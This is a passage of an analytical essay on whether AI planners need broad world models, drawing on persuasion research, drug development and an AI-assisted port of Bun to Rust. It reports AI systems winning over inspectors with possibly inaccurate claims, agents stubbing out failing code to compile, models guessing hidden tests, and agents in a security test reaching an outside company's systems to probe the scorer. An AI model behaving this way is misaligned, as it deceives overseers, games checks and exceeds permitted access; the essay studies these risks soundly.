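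A comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself supports this worry. The more careful self-driving car companies have done better. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies faced much less pressure to be careful, partly because social harms are hard to attribute to a recommendation algorithm. Until somebody gets ill, at least, a planner that talks an inspector out of a test seems closer to the social media case.

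Institutions can protect themselves by requiring several officials to agree. If a planner has a 50 per cent chance of winning over any one official, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of winning over all four officials who decide independently. But their decisions aren't independent if they all rely on a report the planner wrote.

Slow institutions can also hold a planner back while weakening oversight of it. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A slow regulator delays the membrane, but it may take a long time to notice how the planner has been getting its approvals.

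### Leaving people to other people

A third possibility is that the planner does only the technical part. A polymer chemist can design an excellent membrane without knowing how the water company raises money, because other people deal with the investors, inspectors and residents. An AI could work the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing them. They note that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into saying unambiguously what they want.

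This arrangement works best when the interfaces between specialists are stable. For the membrane, the interface might be a page listing its size, the water pressure, the permitted chemicals and the maximum price. If that page stays the same, the chemist doesn't need to understand the people who wrote it. But if the company changes its pumps every few months, a planner would do better if it could predict the changes or persuade the pump engineers not to make them.

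When the company judges success also matters. Scoring the planner on laboratory tests at the handover makes the task output-specified. The planner's chance of success is then the 90 per cent from the earlier example, and the only people worth influencing are those who run or interpret the tests. If the company scores the planner on how many households drink the water ten years later, its chance of success is 37 per cent, and everyone in the example is again worth influencing.

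A specialist can do the technical work brilliantly and still fail because others don't do their part. According to Amodei, a lack of support from the scientific community often delays major discoveries in biology by many years, and he gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. This is one reason scientists who run laboratories learn to write grant applications and cultivate allies. An AI planner responsible for the final result would have the same reason to seek support.

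Companies may also find it inconvenient to keep the parts separate. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to have AI do larger tasks "end-to-end" an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the safety risks to discourage it. Even a company that keeps the parts separate may use AI for those left to people. The manager who deals with residents could ask a model to draft the leaflet about the new water, and persuading people would then be the model's assigned task. An AI would be influencing the residents on the manager's behalf, even though the chemistry planner would still have no reason to influence them.

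### How persuasive AI already is

A plan to influence people also requires the ability to carry it out. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a closely related claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

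In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AIs were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

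The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All the groups except the ordinary workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
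| 56 elite debaters, after about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after about 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (against the AIs in the same experiment) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

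The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

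In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

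These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader suggestion that trained humans are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the slowness of human thought is irrelevant in most areas, and persuasion by text appears to be an exception. But the results don't refute their prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. They had already objected to an earlier test that used donations, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction also allowed the humans to use simple automated tools, whereas the experimenters disabled copying and pasting.

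The results are harder to apply to the inspector. She can take a week over a written application, so the AI's speed may help it less. She also has rules to follow and colleagues to consult, and she could lose her job over a bad decision, while the participants in the experiments had at most £1 at stake. But the fading may not protect her, because an approval she signs today remains valid after she changes her mind. Knowing more about an issue gave participants only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more, though few of them probably knew as much as a professional inspector.

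Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model a position to argue for or a charity to raise money for, along with a strategy. Their experiments therefore measure how well models can persuade when instructed to, not whether they would do so without instructions. A model working on a membrane might never use this ability. To find out, researchers could give a model a technical task in which an inspector's approval raises its score, without asking it to persuade her. They could then compare what it tells the inspector about the membrane's weaknesses with what it tells a colleague who has no say in the decision.

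## Molecular biology, from protein structure to approved drug

The early problems in developing a drug are almost as self-contained as chess, but the late ones depend on as many people as the water company's membrane does. At some point in between, a planner has to model more than molecules to do well.

### Why AlphaFold could stay narrow

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does and how a drug might attach to it, but measuring it in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest for such programs. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than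 the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, describe CASP in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) as a doubly blind experiment held every two years since 1994. Every program has a fixed target, because laboratories have recently measured the structures it must predict but not yet made them public.

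AlphaFold's training relied on the same kind of comparison. The main score lines up the predicted structure with the measured one at many points along the chain and checks each time how far the atoms are from their true positions. Roughly, it is

error = average over *i* and *j* of min(|x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ|, *c*),

where x̂ᵢⱼ and xᵢⱼ are the predicted and measured positions of atom *j* in alignment *i*, and *c* is a cap that prevents a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. The error would be the same if the laboratory that measured the protein had since gone bankrupt.

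DeepMind could train AlphaFold this way because biologists had already measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and deposited the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Even at six months per protein, that is 50,000 years of work. Jumper and colleagues extended the data by having a trained network predict about 350,000 more structures, keeping the high-confidence predictions, and training again on the measured and predicted structures together. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein.

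So AlphaFold did depend on the wider world, but that dependence came before its task began. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) lists what a laboratory must do to measure a structure, including producing enough of the protein, purifying it and finding suitable conditions for the sample. Any step can fail, and only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the archive. AlphaFold's task could leave out reagents and funding because thousands of biologists had already dealt with them.

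Something outside the task can still leave traces in the data. One of the contest's proteins binds a zinc ion, which affects where the surrounding atoms are. AlphaFold doesn't explicitly predict zinc, but it positioned those atoms accurately, presumably because it had learned what zinc-binding sites look like. This doesn't mean that it could learn about politics in the same way, because politics doesn't affect where a protein's atoms are.

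AlphaFold therefore has a knowledge boundary, an action boundary and a goal boundary. It has no effect boundary, since chemists act on its predictions.

### The stages of one drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), an AI system identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, and AI methods then generated rentosertib to block it. It took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies. Rentosertib has since reached the second of three phases of human trials.

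| Stage | What counts as success | What a planner must model to do well | Boundaries that can hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted structure | Closeness to the measured structure | Protein sequences and known structures | Knowledge, action, goal |
| Designed molecule | Predicted grip on the target, absorption and safety | Chemistry, including what chemists can make | Knowledge, action, goal |
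| Synthesis and assay | A measured effect on the target or on cells | Reagents, deliveries, faulty equipment | Goal, and action if the planner can only order standard tests |
| Animal studies | Safety and benefit in animals, shown in a way regulators accept | Whole bodies, regulators' rules | Goal if only the measurements count, action if people run the studies |
| Human trials, phases I to III | Safety, then signs of benefit, then benefit in many patients | Patients, clinics, recruitment, competing treatments | Action if people run the trials |
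| Approval | A regulator's decision | Law, standards of evidence, officials | Action if people deal with the regulator |
| Manufacture and use | Healthier patients over many years | Factories, prices, doctors' habits | None, unless people add controls |

The effect boundary doesn't appear in the last column because success at any stage changes what people do next. The action boundary appears often, but it is weaker than it looks because a planner that can only write a trial plan can still influence the people who read it.

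The design stage is mostly geometry. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) explains that once the structure of one region of TNIK was known, the AI system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds at a particular point in that region and had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) suggests this approach can work when the target mostly keeps one shape that a drug can bind, and treats the drug's progress as support for using AI on well-understood targets. Other targets may be harder, but the difficulty is still chemical.

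### Making and testing the molecule

Once somebody has to make the molecule, a planner can fail because a reagent is impure or a delivery is late. Automated laboratories reduce the human labour at this stage. CABBI (2025), a research centre funded by the US Department of Energy, summarises work by Singh and colleagues on a platform that combines machine learning and language models with laboratory robots. The platform improved two enzymes over four rounds in four weeks, using fewer than 500 variants of each. One became 26 times as active, while the other became 16 times as active and its preference for the desired starting material increased 90-fold.

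*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025) describes a platform that was meant to eliminate the need for human intervention, judgement and expertise. According to the paper, it requires only a protein sequence and a quantifiable way to measure fitness. But people set the boundary of the goal by choosing the enzymes and deciding what to measure. They also needed suppliers such as the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, which features the paper on its website and lists genes among the products used.

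Other laboratories let a general-purpose model choose the experiments. In *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Scientific American reports that an OpenAI model designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, where technicians still work among the machines, and revised them over several rounds. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested protein binders designed by Anthropic's models Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It judged that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv is not a neutral judge, because it sells this kind of testing and published the results with Anthropic.

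Adaptyv's customers, including AI agents, submit protein sequences through a website or a software interface and get measurements back. An agent using this service can affect a real laboratory only by submitting a sequence. It can't choose suppliers or talk to staff, and Adaptyv deals with problems such as late reagent shipments. The service therefore provides a fairly tight action boundary for a planner that has no other way to reach people, but it doesn't limit what the proteins might do once made.

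Where there are no robots, a person has to put an AI's knowledge into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

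The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. More people succeeded at growing cells with language models (68.8 per cent) than without (55.3 per cent), but this difference fell just short of significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

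The participants had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those with language models made their first requests sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right materials, because the models often suggested incorrect reagents and DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. So some of the difficulty was in the biology, and some in manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their results don't show how much later models would help.

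### Animals and patients

Rentosertib reduced scarring in animals, but this stage has to satisfy regulators as well as scientists. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden et al., 2026) notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of safety and efficacy in animals before any human trial. Newer rules, such as the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 in the United States, allow some alternatives. A planner that knew only biology might choose the most informative experiment even if regulators wouldn't accept it. It might also predict effects in animals accurately but be wrong about patients. The paper cites an estimate that animal tests identify only 19 per cent of serious side effects in humans.

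Rentosertib's phase I trial tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. In phase IIa, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 patients in each group. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is the most encouraging result, but the trial mainly tested safety, and such small groups can't establish how well the drug works. A similar trial in the United States is due to include 60 patients.

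Trials use placebos to get reliable evidence, but this also removes one reason for a planner to influence people. How much air patients blow out depends partly on how hard they try, so encouragement from staff can raise their results. If neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking the drug, encouragement raises the placebo group's results just as much, so a planner scored on lung capacity has no reason to arrange it. The planner could still gain by choosing patients who are likely to respond, or by ending the trial before the benefit fades.

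Trials also take much longer than design. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years from start to finish in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA (2026), which produced these figures, attributes the delay to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials, which the IQVIA Institute says have grown by three months. If rentosertib took ten years in trials after its 18 months of design, even instant design would shorten the total by only 13 per cent. To save more time, a planner would have to find patients faster or shorten the gaps between trials, and both depend on people.

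Some evidence suggests that AI-designed drugs do better in early trials. IQVIA found that 75 per cent of "AI-enabled" programmes at smaller drug companies succeeded in phase I over the latest three years, which it describes as a benefit over similar programmes without AI. But phase I mainly tests safety. If a tenth of these drugs eventually won approval, roughly the industry rate, only about 13 per cent of those that passed phase I would get through the remaining stages. Companies that use AI may also differ from others in ways that affect their success.

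### Why drugs fail

Filipova and colleagues reviewed six decades of published data and found that between 80 and 91 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. On average, 77 per cent of the reported failures were for biological reasons, such as poor safety or efficacy. The rest were for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 drugs fail, 69 for biological reasons and 21 for other reasons. A planner that prevented every biological failure could raise the number of successes from 10 to as many as 79, while preventing all the other failures could raise it only to 31. In the membrane example, better chemistry made little difference because people were the main obstacle. Here, a planner has much more to gain from understanding the human body than from winning over investors.

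Several of the researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and the review argues for alternatives to it. A critic offered other explanations for the failures. The team's reply, *Six decades of evidence* (2026), says the critic's evidence doesn't establish that efficacy failures result mainly from decisions made during clinical development. If such decisions do matter a great deal, some of the 69 failures classed as biological were failures of planning.

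Even drug failures with entirely biological causes give a planner a reason to look beyond biology. No archive records a new molecule's effects on thousands of patients the way the Protein Data Bank records the shapes of proteins. A planner can learn some of those effects only from clinical trials, so it needs volunteers, hospitals and money to get better at the biology.

Factors unrelated to the molecule can also affect whether a trial succeeds. *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* (2025) found that the odds of failure were about 90 per cent lower for trials with 50 or more participating centres, after adjusting for several other factors. Having more centres may not be the cause, since a company might run its largest trials on its most promising drugs. But a planner would predict more accurately whether a trial will finish if it had the number of centres.

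### Approval, manufacture and use

Regulators decide whether the evidence is good enough. In the United States, companies have had to prove both safety and efficacy since 1962, and later rules tightened manufacturing standards. A planner that starts work on a drug today may need to predict the rules ten years from now. If its score depends on approval, it also has the same reasons to predict or persuade officials as the membrane planner had with the inspectors. It gains nothing by persuading them if its score depends only on the trial data, but the company may then have to work out for itself what evidence regulators need.

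An approved drug still has to reach patients. A factory must make every batch to the same standard, somebody must pay for the drug, and doctors must prefer it to the alternatives. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* (2025) followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011. Only 49 per cent appeared in a list of the top 3,000 drugs at any point in their first ten years. Sales are an imperfect measure, because a drug for a rare disease can be valuable without selling much. For common diseases, though, a planner scored on how many patients a drug helps would have reason to consider prices and doctors' habits from the beginning. It might choose a slightly weaker molecule because patients can take it as a pill.

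### The people behind an AI discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had made a discovery about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

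Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software for such searches sorts genes by features researchers chose in advance, so it misses anything unusual that they didn't list. If the agents noticed the pattern without being told to look for it, they did part of what the frame problem makes difficult, recognising something relevant that isn't on a list.

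Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents' instructions asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. The database doesn't determine which examples are interesting, so the agents also had to rely on what they had learned about biologists' interests. Their actions had narrower limits than the knowledge they needed, since they searched data and filed reports while human scientists carried out all the experiments.

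Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that his team had been studying the system for years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

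According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN by email that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He raised the possibility that information about it had reached the model through training. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic has said that it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV found no established evidence that it used Mestre's work.

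Yoon and colleagues say that records of the agents' work show Claude finding the pattern by reading the DNA directly. This is evidence that an agent noticed the pattern, but people had done much of the preparatory work. Earlier researchers had identified the underlying enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledges, and others had built the database. Anthropic's scientists chose which family of enzymes to search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

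The results haven't been peer-reviewed. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and Anthropic's scientists now have to find out through laboratory experiments. If the system turns out to edit genes, any medicine based on it will need its own trials in patients, just as rentosertib did.

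## Software engineering, from passing tests to working products

A drug trial takes years and needs patients, but a computer can test a new piece of software in minutes. Software therefore looks more self-contained than medicine, though this depends on what counts as success.

### Five definitions of success

Suppose a clinic asks a planner for a program that lets patients book appointments online. There are at least five ways to define success, and meeting one definition usually requires meeting those above it in the table.

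| Success means | Who or what decides | What the planner has to add to its world model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code compiles | A compiler | The rules of the programming language |
| It passes its tests | The tests | What the program should do in the tested cases |
| Maintainers accept it | The people who look after the code | The project's conventions and plans |
| It runs in production | Months of real use | Other services, heavy traffic, failing hardware, attackers |
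| It serves users | Patients and clinic staff | What people want, their habits, the alternatives |

A compiler translates code into instructions that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A clinic's scheduling program may compile and still book two patients into the same slot. Tests catch such mistakes by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Whether success is defined as compiling or as passing the tests, the task is output-specified, because a computer can decide from the code alone whether it succeeded.

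Maintainers may reject code that works, for example because it duplicates something the project already has. A planner can learn most of a project's conventions by reading the existing code, so defining success as code that maintainers accept widens its world model only a little.

Once the program is in production, with real users, it depends on the company that delivers its reminder emails and on a database that slows down when many people book at once on Monday morning. It also has to withstand attackers, who are harder to plan for than heavy traffic because they look for whatever the planner overlooked.

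Even a program that runs perfectly may not be useful to anyone. If a clinic adds an online booking page, patients might keep phoning because they like to ask the receptionist which doctor to see. A planner scored on the number of online bookings could respond by improving the page, or by persuading the clinic to stop answering the phone.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on this at once. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

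Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the new version is in real use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The agents needed to know almost nothing about Bun's users, because Sumner wanted the new version to behave like the old one. The old version's behaviour was already fixed when the agents started, as the protein structures were in the CASP contest.

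A fixed standard helps only if somebody can check the work against it in detail. Bun's developers had written their tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The easiest way to pass would have been to skip or delete tests, but Sumner reports that this didn't happen, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Where the tests didn't cover something, the agents could consult the old code. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others checked its work for mistakes.

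Rust's compiler also helped. In Zig, programmers have to remember to release memory when the program has finished with it, and mistakes of this kind had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, except in specially marked blocks that contain about 4 per cent of the new code, so getting the code to compile was a stricter test than it would have been in Zig.

It was still a poor standard by itself. When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with placeholders. He had to add a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

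About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code also began interfering with each other by hiding, restoring and discarding unfinished changes. Sumner stopped this by instructing them not to use the commands responsible. Some of Bun's tests could overload the machine, so rather than rely on an instruction, he had the operating system limit their memory and processing power. The machine still crashed several times. Both the instruction and the enforced limit were attempts at an action boundary, but an instruction works only if the agents follow it.

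The translation passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, by Sumner's count, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary number in the code that cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded this limit, but evidently no test did.

A faithful translation also keeps the old version's security weaknesses, so matching that version was not enough to make the new code secure. After adopting the new code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began feeding huge numbers of unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read files, which led to about 15 further proposed changes.

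The port is good evidence that a long, difficult task can be nearly closed. The agents needed to know about two programming languages, several operating systems and the machine they were working on, but very little else. As with AlphaFold, though, people had closed the domain beforehand. Five years of work on Bun had turned users' needs into code and tests. If Sumner had asked for a new feature that would make Bun more popular, the agents would have had no old version to copy.

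### Tests and maintainers

Most programming tasks have weaker standards than Bun's. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of AI coding, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI, along with human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR divided each AI's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. An AI with a rate of 34 per cent therefore scores 50.

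After this adjustment, the AIs' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much harder tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the new study.

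Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The planner could have avoided those failures by understanding the program better, without a wider view of the world. METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the AIs had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

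If maintainers accept only 68 per cent of the fixes that their own projects once accepted, acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing. A planner scored on acceptance could therefore score higher by learning what each maintainer likes, even if this made the code no better.

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). One set of tests fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. Another problem describes one fault, but its tests check whether three have been fixed.

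Those 82 problems alone make up 16 per cent of the full set, well above the 5 to 10 per cent that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in abandoning the benchmark, because leaked answers can make rivals' models look better. OpenAI did find leaked answers in its own model as well as in Anthropic's and Google's.

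Flawed tests can reward knowledge from outside the problem. In one case, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had this setting, and wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model could therefore do better on a seemingly self-contained task by predicting what the tests would check.

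OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. Some tests are too strict or check things that the problem description leaves out. Others are so lax that incomplete solutions pass, and some descriptions are misleading.

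The best models' pass rate on these problems had nevertheless risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions, and others may be guesses or remembered answers.

According to OpenAI, developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions with each other, and weren't trying to define success for anyone who might attempt the problem. Bun's tests suited their purpose better because they were written in a different language from Bun's own code. They mostly had to check what Bun did and couldn't easily require a particular internal function.

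### From code to products

Even good code that maintainers accept may not lead to a better product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can inspect before merging it into the main code.

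The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes. After allowing for those, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

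People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the numerical target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Still, He and colleagues say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

Human review declined as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss slower damage.

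The coding tools produced more changes than people could read, so the company reduced human review. This didn't require any AI to have that as a goal. An AI that only writes code can therefore change how an organisation supervises code, which is a failure of its effect boundary. Reduced review also made the original target easier to reach, because some changes could now be merged without a person's attention.

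Other data suggest that review has weakened more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

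In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affected software work, from writing code to releasing it. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

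Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch, as measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase.

Their preferred explanation for the gap between commits and releases is that people still have to do some of the work in between, such as reviewing code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. To illustrate, suppose that one stage of production combines code *C* and human effort *H* with equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

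output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, doubling *C* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code raises output by only 26 per cent from its starting level.

Several things could explain why more apps haven't led to more use. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor, or that people take time to find and adopt good ones, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. People also have limited time for apps. And the marketplace data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which might be where AI helps most.

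What would help a planner depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers are too busy, knowing more about customers won't get a product released sooner, but persuading the reviewers to approve it might. If the apps are poor because the AI doesn't understand what people want, a wider world model would help. If good apps are hard to find, the planner may gain most from advertising. The gap between code and use shows that technical work isn't enough to succeed, but it doesn't show that the main problem is AI systems' lack of knowledge.

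### A security test in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents given a bounded security test acted on an outside company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The agents in this incident were able to act beyond the test's limited subject, which shows that describing a task narrowly doesn't restrict what agents can do. Sumner had run into a harmless version of this problem when his instructions didn't stop Bun's tests from overloading the machine.

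If METR is right about the motive, the agents needed only a goal of scoring well, not one that concerned the outside company, because the grader is part of the world and information about it can raise the score. That goal seems confined to the test only if we assume that the agents will earn their score by doing the intended work.

One incident can't show how often this happens without a count of similar tests that ended without trouble. It also doesn't show that every action boundary fails, since different controls might have held. METR's judgment about the motive is uncertain too, because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and an agent's behaviour and written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to its actions.

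Security testing is also an unusual domain because it tests the skill of getting into computer systems, so agents that are good at it already have much of what they need to cross an action boundary made of software. Like o1's escape from its test environment, the incident doesn't support the claim that a good enough planner models the whole world. A program that only predicts protein structures has neither this skill nor any way to use it, and would have stayed within its task even if its developers had secured the test just as badly.

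## Economic forecasting and predictions that change what they predict

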